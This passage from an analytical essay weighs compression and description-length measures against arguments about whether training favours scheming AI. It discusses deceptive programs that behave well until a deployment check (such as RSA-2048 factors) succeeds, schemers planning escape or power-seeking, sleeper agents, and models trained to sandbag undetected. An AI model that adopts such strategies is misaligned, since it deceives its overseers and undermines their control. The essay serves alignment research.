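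### A limit on computation

Kolmogorov complexity ignores decoding time altogether. Finzi and colleagues define a measure, epiplexity, that takes it into account in a different way from Levin's. They consider every program that assigns probabilities to possible datasets and can do so within T steps. Among these, they pick the one for which

program length + expected bits for the data

is smallest. The length of this program is the epiplexity, which stands for the structure that an observer with limited computation can find in the data. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, which such an observer can only treat as noise.

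The loop and the table show how the time limit affects epiplexity. The loop takes 200 bits and a million steps per answer, and the table takes about 1,049,000 bits and 20 steps. Suppose the dataset consists of ten million random inputs with their answers, and no other program predicts the answers. If the limit is two million steps per answer, the loop is the best program and the epiplexity is 200 bits. If the limit is 1,000 steps, the loop is too slow. The table is then the best program, because it saves ten million bits on the answers, and the epiplexity rises to about 1,049,000 bits. With only 500,000 answers, the table would add more bits than it saves. The best program under the 1,000-step limit would then guess, so the epiplexity would be close to zero and all 500,000 bits would count as noise.

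Epiplexity limits a program's running time but doesn't penalize time used within that limit. Two programs of equal length count the same if both finish in time, even if one is much faster, and a program that exceeds the limit by a single step doesn't count at all. Epiplexity is therefore a simplicity measure with a time cutoff rather than a speed prior, which would prefer the faster of two equally long programs.

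Relaxing the limit cannot lengthen the best total description, but it can shift bits between structure and noise in either direction. Finzi and colleagues expect epiplexity to grow with computation on typical data, because larger networks trained for longer find more patterns. They also give a counterexample, and the loop is another, since a looser limit lets a 200-bit program replace a million-bit table.

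The output of a good pseudorandom generator has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program with a short seed prints the whole sequence. But without the seed, no reasonably fast program can tell the sequence from coin flips. Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is therefore almost as high as possible and its epiplexity almost zero.

Epiplexity is estimated by searching among neural networks instead of all programs, and both the training run and the predictions count towards the computation limit. In one experiment, networks learned to predict the result of 48 steps of a cellular automaton, a row of 64 cells in which each new value depends on the cell and its two neighbors. The rules differ only in an eight-entry table. Rule 15 gives a periodic pattern, which the networks learned quickly, so both entropy and epiplexity were low. The networks made no progress on rule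 30, which gave high entropy and no measurable epiplexity. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high. All three rules have tiny programs, so the difference comes from how much a network with limited computation can use as a shortcut.

The order of the data also affects the measurements. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games with the moves before the final position, and on the same games with the position first. Predicting the moves from the position is harder than the routine task of working out the position from the moves, and with enough computation, both the measured noise and the measured structure were greater when the position came first. Shannon entropy would be the same for both orders, and Kolmogorov complexity nearly the same.

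Qiu and colleagues made a similar comparison using the length of their own code, with 5 billion tokens of each type of data. Random strings and endlessly repeated strings left almost no structure in the network, images left a substantial amount, and text left the most. The prequential length was similar for random strings, images and text because it includes the noise.

### Describing a change to a known network

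So far the receiver has started from random weights. A receiver who already holds a pretrained network needs to know only how the new one differs from it. The number of bits needed to describe that difference is a conditional description length, like K(x|y) for strings.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained network on a narrower task, and its labels give a simple upper bound on the bits needed to describe the fine-tuned network to someone who has the original. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a network on 100 examples with yes-or-no labels. A receiver who has the pretrained network, the inputs and the training procedure can reproduce the result from 100 bits, one for each label, even if fine-tuning changed every one of a billion weights. If the receiver doesn't have the inputs, the message must include them too.

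A prequential code can be shorter when the pretrained network already predicts many of the labels. Donoway and colleagues developed the excess description length mainly for this case, to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an existing ability from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. They use simplified models of learning to show how the measure should behave. For instance, if a task consists of 100 separate facts and each training example shows one of them at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to cover them all. The information gained per example then rises as coverage nears completion, but it would not rise this way for a network that could already predict the facts.

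In another of their models, one label removes many bits of uncertainty. Suppose a network considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" for a certain input. If the label is "yes", it identifies the rule and removes 10 bits of uncertainty. Encoding the label also takes 10 bits, because the network gave "yes" a probability of 1/1,024. This is more than Donoway and colleagues allow. They say that a single label can add no more bits to the code than the logarithm of the number of possible labels, which is one bit here, but that limit holds only on average. A few examples can thus change a network's behavior greatly, but the code length reflects how surprising they were.

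Behavior on rare inputs barely affects these measures, even if the rule that produces it is long and complicated. Donoway and colleagues calculate that a rule that saves one bit on one input in a thousand improves the expected loss by only 0.001 bits per example.

### Very small adapters

Another way to bound the change is to limit how many numbers the training may adjust. In the method behind "intrinsic dimension", the original weights θ₀ stay fixed and the new weights are

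θ = θ₀ + P z,

where P is a large random matrix and z is a short list of trained numbers. The receiver can generate P from a shared seed, so the sender transmits only z. Blier and Ollivier converted earlier results of this kind into bits. For networks that started from random weights, they give at least 9,280 bits for 90% accuracy on MNIST and 92,800 bits for 70% on CIFAR-10. At 32 bits each, that is room for 290 and 2,900 numbers.

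Pretraining makes the list much shorter relative to the size of the network. In 2021, Aghajanyan and colleagues found that training about 200 numbers was enough to fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model with more than a hundred million weights, to most of its usual performance on a language task. At 32 bits per number, the change takes 6,400 bits. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, a 2026 paper, reduced the count to 13. At 16 bits per number, that takes 208 bits, the same as 26 characters of plain text.

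Low-rank adapters are a more common way to restrict fine-tuning. An adapter of rank 1 adds to a weight matrix the product of one column and one row of numbers. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, this means training 10,000 numbers (160,000 bits at 16 bits each) instead of 25 million. Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that rank-1 adapters can make a language model broadly misaligned. After fine-tuning on one narrow kind of harmful answer, the model also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This is not scheming, because the model is not behaving well in training as a strategy.

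These numbers are small because the receiver already has the pretrained network. Imagine a network that contains two complete procedures and one weight that selects between them. Changing the selection takes one bit, although each procedure might take a billion bits to describe. A tiny adapter that works therefore shows that the new behavior is close to something the pretrained network could already do, but not that the behavior has a short description from scratch. Marty and colleagues similarly expect pretraining in general to reduce the number of bits needed to describe complex rules before fine-tuning begins, though they did not test this.

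The size of an adapter also doesn't measure the computation used to find it. An adapter of thirteen numbers may be the result of a long search, as a short requential message is.

After training, a developer can add these changes to the existing weights, which leaves the parameter count, the operations per token and the depth unchanged.

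## What the arguments about scheming charge for

A network that already has concepts of honesty and reward needs only a small change to pursue one instead of the other. The simplicity argument for scheming depends on the size of that change, and the speed argument against scheming depends on how much extra reasoning a schemer does. The best-known estimates use parameters for the change and steps for the extra reasoning, so it is not obvious how to weigh them against each other.

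### What a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith mostly measures an algorithm's simplicity by how many parameters it takes up, rather than by its length when rewritten as code. Counting parameters doesn't require choosing a programming language, and parameters are a resource that training has to allocate. An algorithm that uses fewer of them leaves more for other purposes, which should raise the network's reward. He also warns against calling something simple just because it has a high prior probability, since the claim that training favors simplicity would then be true by definition.

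His upper estimate of the saving assumes a model with a trillion parameters. If at most 1% of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would then save about a millionth of the network's parameters.

This overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty and reward in order to behave well in training. The relevant measure is the goal's conditional description length, the number of bits needed to specify the goal to a network that already has these concepts. Carlsmith discusses a toy model in which the network keeps its concepts in a numbered list and its goal is a pointer to one entry, though he doubts anyone should rely on this model. If the intended goal is entry 12,634 and reward is entry 35,364, the pointers take 14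 and 16 bits. A schemer can have any of many goals, so training could pick one from the first hundred entries, which takes at most 7 bits. Even with 2^50 concepts, an average pointer needs no more than 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most 50 parameters out of a trillion.

Whether that saving is small depends on the prior. Carlsmith compares shares of the network's resources, and as a share the saving is negligible. Under a simplicity prior in the strict sense, the relative weight of two programs depends only on the difference in their lengths, so a program 50 bits shorter gets 2^50, or about 10^15, times the weight.

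Under such a prior, having many possible goals also increases schemers' combined weight. A thousand schemers with equally long programs together have about as much weight as one program that is ten bits shorter. If all 2^50 concepts could serve as a schemer's goal, and each took 50 bits to specify, the schemers' combined weight would equal that of one program with no goal to specify. In this example, the variety of goals therefore can't make up for more than 50 bits of extra machinery.

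Carlsmith doubts that training selects for simple goals this strongly. If it did, and "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, we should expect schemers that want hydrogen even when training involved only gold coins. Concepts used often in training may become simpler to point to, but that would favor the intended goal and reward at least as much as a schemer's goal. Strong selection for simplicity would also remove one motive for scheming, because a schemer gains nothing by behaving well to protect its present goal if training will replace that goal with a simpler one anyway.

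### What the extra reasoning takes

Schemers decide to behave well in training and check for a chance to escape or seize power. Some might also work against their developers in the meantime, for instance by hiding flaws in code, and would have to plan how to avoid being caught.

Carlsmith thinks a schemer's decision to behave well could be easy. He expects checking whether it can safely misbehave to take considerably more thought if people monitor it closely and keep setting traps. Sabotage would take even more thought and would often directly lower the reward, but a schemer doesn't need to do it.

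To compare this extra computation with the benefit of a simpler goal, he imagines a feedforward network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 sequential steps. If deciding to behave well takes ten steps, and the network can't start its task until it has decided, the decision uses about 0.1% of what he calls compute. The simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters, and he finds it hard to see why this saving should matter more.

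The 0.1% is a share of depth, and the share of total operations could be far smaller, because a few neurons can work on the decision while the others in the same layers do something else useful. If the decision occupies a million weights out of a trillion, it takes 0.0001% of the parameters and 0.0001% of the operations, which just offsets the largest saving Carlsmith allows for the goal. He acknowledges that the calculation may not apply to models that can do this reasoning in parallel with other work. His conclusion is safer if the goal is only a pointer, because a schemer then uses fewer parameters overall only if its extra reasoning needs fewer than 50 weights of its own.

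The decision could also use more than 0.1% of the network's depth. By the formula of Sheffield and colleagues, a layer of a large transformer contains about 86 elementary steps, so ten steps take up only part of one layer. A decision that took ten whole layers would use 1% of the depth of a 1,000-layer network and 12.5% of an 80-layer one.

Levin's measure reverses Carlsmith's conclusion, because running 0.1% longer adds only 0.0014 bits, which a one-bit saving on the goal would outweigh. Carlsmith's comparison requires a prior, or a training process, that is about as sensitive to a given share of computation as to the same share of parameters.

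Carlsmith's best guess is that the disadvantage of the reasoning outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal, and in his introduction he adds "substantially". He also says that both could be too small to matter, since training may not be sensitive to differences of 0.1%. Developers could increase the disadvantage by putting models under time pressure, making them reason in readable text or setting traps that are harder to recognize. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment* summarizes Hubinger's less hopeful view that deceptive models are simpler but slower than aligned ones and that a bias toward less computation would make models uncompetitive.

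### Three programs

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an anonymous 2022 post, makes the trade-off between program length and running time explicit by giving every part of a program a penalty c for description length and a penalty t for running time. It compares three programs that do equally well in training. All three contain the same knowledge of the world and the same optimizer, which searches for actions that serve a given objective.

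The honest program stores the training objective, or a close stand-in for it, and optimizes that.

The slow deceiver stores only the simplest possible goal. In every episode it reasons that it has to get through training to pursue this goal, works out what the training rewards, and does that.

The fast deceiver stores the training objective, its own simple goal, and a check for whether it has been deployed. The check looks for something that training can't fake, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has factored it. Until the check succeeds, the program pursues the training objective.

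Leaving out the shared optimizer and knowledge, the description costs are

honest: c(objective)

slow deceiver: c(simple goal) + c(planning beyond the task)

fast deceiver: c(objective) + c(simple goal) + c(check).

The fast deceiver contains everything the honest program does and more, so it is longer. It is also slower, because it runs the check before doing the same work. A prior that penalizes length and running time therefore favors the honest program, whatever the weight on each, though perhaps only slightly.

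The slow deceiver is a shorter program than the honest one if its simple goal and additional planning together take fewer bits to store than the objective. But it runs for longer, because it has to derive the objective in every episode and reason about the world outside training. How a prior weighs bits against steps determines which of the two it favors.

The author guesses that storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than deriving it, because a search has to consider and reject other candidates. The main example is chess programs, which need an exponential increase in computing power to make up for a few years of better rules of thumb. This shows that stored knowledge can replace a great deal of search, but not the rate at which training exchanges one for the other, and the author calls the intuition vague.

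One commenter objected to the shared optimizer, arguing that a network may have no general search procedure that accepts any goal, because training had to shape whatever does the searching toward particular goals. Carlsmith has a similar reservation about analyses in which schemers differ from other systems only in a "goal slot".

### The ranking under each measure

These invented figures illustrate how the ranking depends on the measure. The honest program takes a billion steps and uses 10,000 bits for the training objective. The slow deceiver uses 100 bits for its goal and 400 for planning beyond the task. It also takes 80 million extra steps to derive the objective and 20 million to reason about the outside world. The fast deceiver adds 100 bits for its goal, plus 1,000 bits and a million steps for its check.

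For the network versions, suppose each weight stores 4 bits and takes part in two operations per input. Fifty million weights spread over 15 layers can then do the slow deceiver's extra reasoning. The table shows how much of the network each function needs, as a difference from the honest program.

| | Slow deceiver | Fast deceiver | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length (bits) | −9,500 | +1,100 | slow deceiver |
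| Kt (bits) | −9,499.9 | +1,100 | slow deceiver |
| Parameters, if the extra reasoning needs its own weights | +50 million | +0.5 million | honest |
| FLOPs in that case | +100 million | +1 million | honest |
| Parameters, if the network does this reasoning anyway | −2,375 | +275 | slow deceiver |
| FLOPs in that case | −4,750 | +550 | slow deceiver |
| Depth (layers) | 0 to +15 | 0 to +1 | honest, or a tie |

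The time penalty in Kt hardly matters, because the slow deceiver's 10% longer running time adds only 0.14 bits. A logarithmic penalty would have to add about 69,000 bits for each doubling of the running time to favor the honest program. A penalty proportional to the number of steps would favor it at one bit per 10,000 steps.

Parameters and FLOPs always give the same ranking in the table, because in a plain feedforward network more operations require more weights. The slow deceiver therefore does better on both measures or worse on both, and the trade-off between simplicity and speed that the post describes doesn't arise. The trade-off returns in networks that reuse their weights, such as looped models and models that write out their reasoning, because a schemer can think for longer there without needing more parameters.

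It is harder to say how much depth deception adds. The fast deceiver can run its check alongside the task and use the result only at the end, which adds almost no depth. The slow deceiver has to work out the objective before it can pursue it. If the honest program also has to read the whole request before it can start, the slow deceiver can work out the objective during that reading and may add no depth.

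### Storing the objective or working it out

The slow deceiver is a short program only if it can find the training objective with little stored information. A commenter on the post worried that it would still have to learn some pointer to the objective to do well in training. If that pointer took 10,000 bits, the deceiver would lose its advantage in length.

Another commenter argued instead that deriving the objective should take hardly any extra time, because a capable system works out what is wanted of it in the normal course of planning. The author replied that an honest program could then do the same. It would store only the goal of finding out what its environment rewards and doing that, rather than a detailed objective.

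This fourth program removes most of the slow deceiver's advantage in length. If its goal takes 600 bits, it is 9,400 bits shorter than the original honest program and only 100 bits longer than the slow deceiver. It also takes 20 million fewer steps than the slow deceiver because it doesn't think about the outside world. The commenter answered that "I want X" is still shorter, even in English, than wanting to figure out what the environment wants. That may be so, but the dispute is then about the lengths of two short goals, as in Carlsmith's discussion of pointers, rather than the complexity of human values.

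The post also proposes a way to train against the slow deceiver. Developers would start a network with very few rounds of computation per action and add more only until it performs well. In the example, the honest program and the fast deceiver can finish within 1.05 billion steps but the slow deceiver cannot, and the honest program is the shorter of the two that remain. At 1.2 billion steps all three programs fit, and the slow deceiver is the shortest. Like the limit in epiplexity, this cutoff does not favor programs that finish early. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of this literature, expresses doubt that developers could increase the computation in small enough steps to separate the programs, and predicts that the method would be too expensive.

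A schemer could also save time by caching its decision to do well in training and looking it up later, which would take almost no time. Carlsmith notes that the cached decision might take up parameters, just as a goal does. A slow deceiver that cached the whole training objective would be longer than the honest program. Training might also keep the cached decision, which produces the good behavior, and remove the goal that led to it, so the system would no longer be a schemer. The result of checking for a chance to escape is harder to cache because it can change.

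A system can avoid this problem if it has a memory outside its weights that lasts from one episode to the next. The slow deceiver could then spread its 100 million extra steps over 10,000 episodes, at 10,000 steps per episode, and store the result without using weights or program text. The post concedes that there may be no effective speed prior in this case and recommends avoiding such memory. A commenter suggested that one could still penalize thinking time per chess move or per predicted word. That would limit how much the system could think on each move or word, but not how much thinking it could accumulate over many of them.

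Within a single answer, a transformer can reuse its earlier work through attention, but this saves only a limited amount of depth. Later tokens can use a conclusion reached in layer 10 at an earlier token only from layer 11 on. If the whole task depends on that conclusion, work on the task can't start before layer 11 at any token, unless the model writes the conclusion down.

### Reasoning that takes up weights

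A commenter on Carlsmith's report disputed the argument that schemers are likely because so many goals lead to scheming, and argued that counting parameters gives evidence against schemers. By the logic he was disputing, he said, an image generator should first draw a llama, delete it and then draw the picture the user asked for, since there are many possible llamas and only one direct solution. That logic fails because drawing a llama requires particular weights. A network that skips this step can set those weights in any way that doesn't disturb the rest of the network, and there are far more such settings than there are llamas.

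The earlier figures show how demanding this is for schemers. If extra reasoning fixes 1,000 weights to 4 bits of precision each, it reduces the number of suitable weight settings by a factor of 2^4,000. Having 2^50 goals to choose from offsets a factor of only 2^50, which is equivalent to fixing about 13 weights.

This consequence is weaker for program length, because a program can call its planning routine a second time with a different question, which takes a few more bits of code and a lot more time. The commenter therefore distinguished code length, which doesn't measure how much a program computes, from parameter count, which grows with the circuits that do the computing.

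He also expected networks to favor shallow solutions. A single circuit that spans all the layers fits in only one position. Two independent circuits of half that depth, with the same total number of weights, can be placed at various depths relative to each other, so more settings of the weights implement them. A schemer's reasoning would be at a disadvantage because each step needs the one before, which takes a deeper circuit.

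Someone disputed this comparison in a reply. The original commenter had described the honest system as one that figures out how to do well in training and does it, and the schemer as one that does the same after some unnecessary preliminaries. According to the reply, figuring out how to do well is the hard part. A system without a long-term goal needs a stored specification of what doing well means, while a schemer can derive it, so the schemer's reasoning would replace stored information instead of adding to it.

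These positions correspond to the two pairs of rows for parameters and FLOPs in the table. If the reasoning needs weights of its own, the schemer needs far more of both, and saving a few thousand weights doesn't make up for that. If the network does the reasoning anyway, the schemer needs extra parameters and FLOPs only to connect the result to its behavior. A model trained to carry out long projects for people plausibly has to plan toward distant goals, work out what its users want and understand how they will judge the result. The more of this reasoning it does for its ordinary work, the weaker the commenter's argument is.

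A schemer can need extra computation even when the network already has a planning circuit. Each layer runs only once in a forward pass, so if a planning circuit in layers 20 to 30 is being used for the user's task, it can't also plan how to gain power on that pass. The second plan needs a second circuit or another pass. The schemer's reasoning needs no extra circuit or pass only if the network already computes the particular conclusions the schemer needs. The network probably already works out what the user wants, but it probably doesn't work out whether now is a good moment to escape unless training includes tasks that depend on the answer.

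### Could the smallest circuit be a schemer?

Extra reasoning adds gates to a circuit, so a preference for the smallest circuit might seem to rule out schemers. In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano was fairly convinced that Solomonoff's prior would favor "daemons", programs that predict well only because doing so currently serves some goal of their own. He attributed this to the unlimited computation the prior allows, and asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon too.

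His intuition was that it could not. If a daemon uses complex reasoning to answer the question "Should I predict well?", a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and fix the answer as "yes". Suppose 1,000 gates do this reasoning and output a single bit, which is 1 for every input in the problem. Replacing these gates with a constant 1 gives a smaller circuit with the same outputs, but without the reasoning that could lead it to stop predicting well.

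This works only if the 1,000 gates do nothing else. If the task also needs them, removing them saves nothing, and the smallest circuit may keep them. Christiano mentions the extreme case of a daemon so scrambled by cryptography that no efficient procedure could turn it into a smaller circuit. A smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof couldn't rely on building it efficiently, and training might not find it.

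The review of the speed-prior literature conjectures more broadly that, for tasks that don't require deception, a program is not deceptive if it is minimal in average steps, maximum steps, circuit size or circuit depth among all programs that perform equally well. The same intuition underlies all four measures, but it supports some better than others. Deceptive planning always adds to the average number of steps, and it adds to circuit size unless the task needs the same gates. A penalty on maximum steps can miss deceptive planning, which is why Colognese, in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022), prefers penalizing the average. A circuit of minimal depth can contain any amount of deceptive reasoning, as long as that reasoning runs in parallel with the task and takes no longer.

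Hubinger argued in 2019 that even the smallest circuit might be deceptive. As the review summarizes it, the smallest circuit that can handle a great variety of tasks may be one that searches for a solution when given a task, rather than storing a solution for each. The pressure to be small applies to the searching circuit, not to the programs it finds. But the easiest search to build may be one that looks for simple programs, which would bring back the simplicity prior and its supposed preference for schemers.

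A rough calculation shows how many different tasks there must be before an internal search saves space. Trying all programs of 20 bits for 1,000 steps each takes about a billion steps, so the unrolled circuit has at least about a billion gates. If storing the solution to one task takes 10,000 gates, the search saves space only when there are more than 100,000 tasks. A program that could scheme would surely be much longer than 20 bits, and trying all programs of 100 bits would take more than 10^33 gates. The internal search would therefore have to be guided, as gradient descent is, which leaves the original question of whether a guided search favors schemers.

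Hubinger also sketched a proof that if the smallest circuit for some set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, one can construct a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. One reader pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any other property. The converse is trivial, because a single task is also a set of tasks. On this reading, the proof shows that two open questions are equivalent but answers neither. Someone replied, agreeing that the proof is more general than it looks but arguing that the account of internal search is a plausible reason to think the proof's premise holds. The person who compared the three programs did not fully accept the proof either.

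Another commenter found the argument reasonably convincing but asked whether the preference for small circuits was the cause of the problem. In Hubinger's scenario, the deceptive program comes from an internal search that doesn't penalize computation. If penalizing computation were a safe and competitive way to search, the outer training process could reward systems that used the same kind of search internally. People evaluating a forecast, for instance, could trust it more if it came from such a search. The commenter called it totally unclear whether this would work when one search runs inside another. The review describes a toy model that runs more and more programs side by side, much as Schmidhuber's procedure does, but the model's behavior changed too abruptly to show when a fast search would also find fast programs.

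## What compression results show about those arguments

A compression result can bear on a claim about scheming only through the quantity it reduces.

| Kind of result | What it reduces | Claim it can bear on |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Bits per weight, and gates per multiplication | Simplicity, and to a lesser degree circuit size |
| Prequential and requential codes | Length of a message that reproduces the trained network | Simplicity |
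| Small adapters | Length of a message that turns a known network into a new one | Simplicity, for networks with a common origin |
| Pruning of scattered weights | Nonzero weights | Circuit size, and simplicity if the positions count too |
| Expert sparsity | Operations per token, relative to stored weights | None, because developers fix it before training |
| Layer removal | Steps in sequence, along with weights and operations | Speed and circuit size |
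| Distillation | Parameters, and usually operations | Circuit size, and speed if the student is shallower |

An argument from compressed networks to schemers also depends on the assumptions that training favored the smaller size, that the measurement is fine enough to distinguish a schemer from an honest system, and that the compressed network still behaves like the original in unusual situations.

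### Sufficient size and preferred size

If a network keeps its scores with a tenth of its weights, a tenth is enough for those scores, but this doesn't show that training favors small functions, because the other functions that fit the training data may be just as small. Showing such a bias requires at least two functions that fit the data, a size for each, and a record of which one training finds. Mingard and colleagues and Marty and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, but most compression studies start from a single trained network and have nothing to compare it with.

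*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), a post that disputes the case for expecting schemers, describes networks that would allow such a comparison. Researchers added a term to the training loss that rewarded a classifier for doing badly on held-out examples. The resulting networks fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, although solutions that generalize badly lay close to its path through weight space.

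The good and bad networks have the same number of parameters, operations and layers, so these counts can't explain why ordinary training ends at the good ones. Their compressed sizes might explain it. If the bad networks needed many more bits, that would be evidence that training tends to find networks with short descriptions. Testing this requires compressing both kinds of network.

### Priors on programs and networks of fixed size

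In the discussion of the post, one of its two authors objected that Solomonoff's prior, speed priors and circuit priors don't apply to deep learning. These priors compare programs or circuits of different sizes. Gradient descent only adjusts the weights of an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed, so no candidate is shorter or faster than another.

Hubinger answered that it is easy to restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does. His opponent doubted this and asked for an example.

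One can build an example from Hubinger's reply to another part of the post. The post argues there that counting possibilities would wrongly predict that networks never generalize, since nearly all functions that fit the training data get most other answers wrong. He replied that one should count programs instead of functions, because anyone can pad a short program with comments that do nothing.

Suppose every program must be exactly 100 bits long, and the computer ignores everything after an end marker. A procedure that takes 20 bits, including the marker, leaves 80 bits free, so it appears in 2^80 programs. A procedure that takes 30 bits appears in 2^70. Someone who picks a 100-bit program at random will get the shorter procedure 1,024 times as often, as under Solomonoff's prior. Fixing the length excludes procedures of more than 100 bits but still favors short ones.

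In a neural network, weights that don't affect the output correspond to the comments in a program. The two-part code of Urdshals and colleagues reflects this by giving short descriptions to functions that fill a large volume of the weight space. Ryan Greenblatt, another participant in the exchange, similarly suggested reading Hubinger's "bits" as the number needed to single out a set of networks in the space of initial weights. The effective size of a function can therefore vary within a network of fixed nominal size.

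This answers the objection for simplicity priors, but only for simplicity relative to a given architecture. Hubinger said he would be happy to count over the actual weight space, but that nobody understands it well enough to do so effectively.

Most of the objection holds for speed priors. Padding favors short procedures regardless of how long they take to run. A preference for large volumes penalizes total work only indirectly, and only in networks that can't reuse their weights to compute for longer.

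Participants also disagreed about whether Solomonoff's prior is a useful model. The post's author said that deep learning doesn't approximate it in any meaningful sense. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) cites a 2025 paper in which Wan and Mei argue that language models do approximate it. Even if Wan and Mei are right, the choice of computer could easily shift description lengths by more than the few dozen bits that separate two goals.

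### A few hundred bits in a billion

In Hubinger's version of the counting argument, the decisive differences may be small. He assumes that a schemer and an aligned system share the same world model and search procedure, and differ only in their objective. The simplest aligned objective takes *a* bits. A schemer needs *l* bits to have some long-term goal and *b* more to specify which one. Since almost any long-term goal will do, the *b* bits can take almost any value, like comments in a program, and they hardly reduce the total weight of schemers as a group. That group therefore has more weight than the aligned system if *l* is less than *a*.

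If l = 30, b = 50 and a = 60, the simplest schemer needs 80 bits for its objective, 20 more than the aligned system. Yet schemers together have 2^30 (about a billion) times the aligned system's weight. Greenblatt pointed out that the argument assumes only one objective leads to high reward without scheming, but that there may be many close substitutes. Hubinger agreed that this complicates the argument.

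The world model and the search procedure do not affect this comparison, but they account for nearly all of a whole-model measurement. For a network with a billion parameters, 4-bit weights and the requential code give valid upper bounds that differ by about 3 billion bits. Even a better method, accurate to within 1% of a billion bits, could be off by 10 million bits, which is 20,000 times larger than a 500-bit difference.

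Repeating the measurement would hardly help. If the measured size varied by a million bits (0.1%) between training runs, researchers would need about 200 million networks of each kind to reduce the standard error of the difference to 100 bits. Averaging also wouldn't remove any consistent error in the method, such as always describing one kind of circuit with more bits than necessary.

Conditional description length avoids most of this error. A standard theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, the symmetry of information, implies that for a schemer S and an honest program H

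K(S) − K(H) ≈ K(S|H) − K(H|S),

with an error that grows only with the logarithm of the lengths. For programs of a billion bits, that logarithm is about 30. Everything the two programs share has disappeared from the right-hand side.

For example, to turn the honest program into the slow deceiver from the earlier comparison, a sender must supply 500 bits for the simple goal and the extra planning, plus perhaps 200 bits of editing instructions. The reverse change takes 10,000 bits for the training objective and the same 200 for editing. The difference is 700 − 10,200, or −9,500 bits. A 10% error in each number would not change the sign. But even in this example, the theorem cannot determine whether a goal takes 7 bits or 14, because its own error is larger.

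Of the existing experiments, those on small adapters come closest to measuring such a quantity. The smallest adapters take only a few hundred bits, so they are at least on the right scale. To test the simplicity claim, researchers would start from one pretrained network and look for the smallest adapter that produces a schemer and the smallest that produces an honest system with the same behavior in training. The result would hold only for that network, because it may already contain most of one system and little of the other. Urdshals and colleagues also caution that it is unclear how the number of adjustable parameters needed for fine-tuning relates to the effective size of the whole network.

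Prequential codes are less suitable, even when they start from a pretrained network, as Donoway and colleagues' excess description length does. If a network that will become a schemer and one that will become honest predict the labels equally well throughout training, their codes are equally long, no matter how different their goals are.

### Two readings of unused capacity

Large networks often have more weights than they need. *SparseGPT* removed 100 billion with little loss of performance. The slow deceiver's extra reasoning, at 50 million weights, would take up 0.05% of that surplus. Lack of room is therefore no reason to think training can't produce schemers, and a speed or circuit-size argument that relies on scarcity is much weaker.

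The same surplus weakens the simplicity argument. Carlsmith counted parameters on the grounds that a simpler goal frees some of them to increase reward in other ways. In the version of the comparison where the network does the extra reasoning anyway, the slow deceiver needs 2,375 fewer weights. Freeing that many would add little reward in a network that already has 100 billion spare weights.

Weak pressure on size doesn't favor schemers either. Suppose that training penalizes every weight in use by the same small amount. If the extra reasoning needs its own weights, the schemer uses 50 million weights for it and saves 2,375, a ratio of about 21,000 to one. Halving the penalty per weight leaves this ratio unchanged but makes size matter less. If the pressure is weak enough, other factors decide the outcome, such as which solution training finds first.

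However, the pressure can be strong even when a network has many surplus weights. Under a preference for functions with large volumes, spare weights are an advantage because they make the volume large. Training with a strong preference of this kind would produce networks that are easy to prune, but the preference would not push the spare weights to zero. The penalty for using a weight also wouldn't shrink as the network grew, because fixing 1,000 weights reduces the volume by the same factor whether the network has a million weights or a trillion. A pruned network alone can't show whether training had no preference about size or a strong preference for functions that leave most weights free.

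In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger argued that larger networks weaken the speed prior and strengthen the simplicity prior. A larger network can represent algorithms that take more computation, so training can choose the simplest from a wider range. Qiu and colleagues' finding that larger networks have shorter descriptions at equal performance is consistent with his claim about simplicity. Hubinger also argued that larger networks must be closer to a simplicity prior because they generalize better, but this argument is weaker because the conclusion follows only if simplicity is the sole source of good generalization.

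He also cited his own work on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave deceptively under certain conditions. Later safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones, as one would expect if spare capacity made deception easy to keep. A critic in the thread replied that the researchers had planted the behavior, so the result concerns whether training removes existing deception, not whether training would produce deception as a means to some other goal.

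### What an average can hide

Compression studies usually judge a network by its average loss or its score on a benchmark, and neither is sensitive to rare behavior. If a behavior affects one token in a million, and losing it raises the loss on that token by 10 bits, the average loss rises by 0.00001 bits. When Jang and colleagues removed 70% of the weights of LLaMA-2-7B, one of the gentler cases of heavy pruning, the average loss rose by about 0.45 bits per token. The network could have lost or kept tens of thousands of such behaviors without visibly changing that figure.

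Compression damages image classifiers unevenly. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker and colleagues (2019) found that even heavy pruning hardly changed overall accuracy but hurt performance on some images far more than on others. The worst-affected images tended to be ones that people also find hard to classify. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a study of pruned systems for detecting network intrusions, treats it as established that pruning hurts rare classes.

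Equal averages can also be deliberate. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which one team trained models to underperform on purpose and another tried to find them. These models imitated the scores of weaker models so well that tests based on accuracy failed to detect them.

Attempts to seize power may be rare, but a schemer's reasoning can run in every episode, so rarity alone does not show that compression removes scheming. The slow deceiver needs its reasoning to work out what training rewards. Pruning that reasoning would ruin its performance, so a method that preserves performance should preserve the reasoning too. The fast deceiver's check for deployment contributes nothing to its performance in training. Pruning could remove the check or leave it in place, and the average loss would look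 the same either way.

### Changes that rounding undoes

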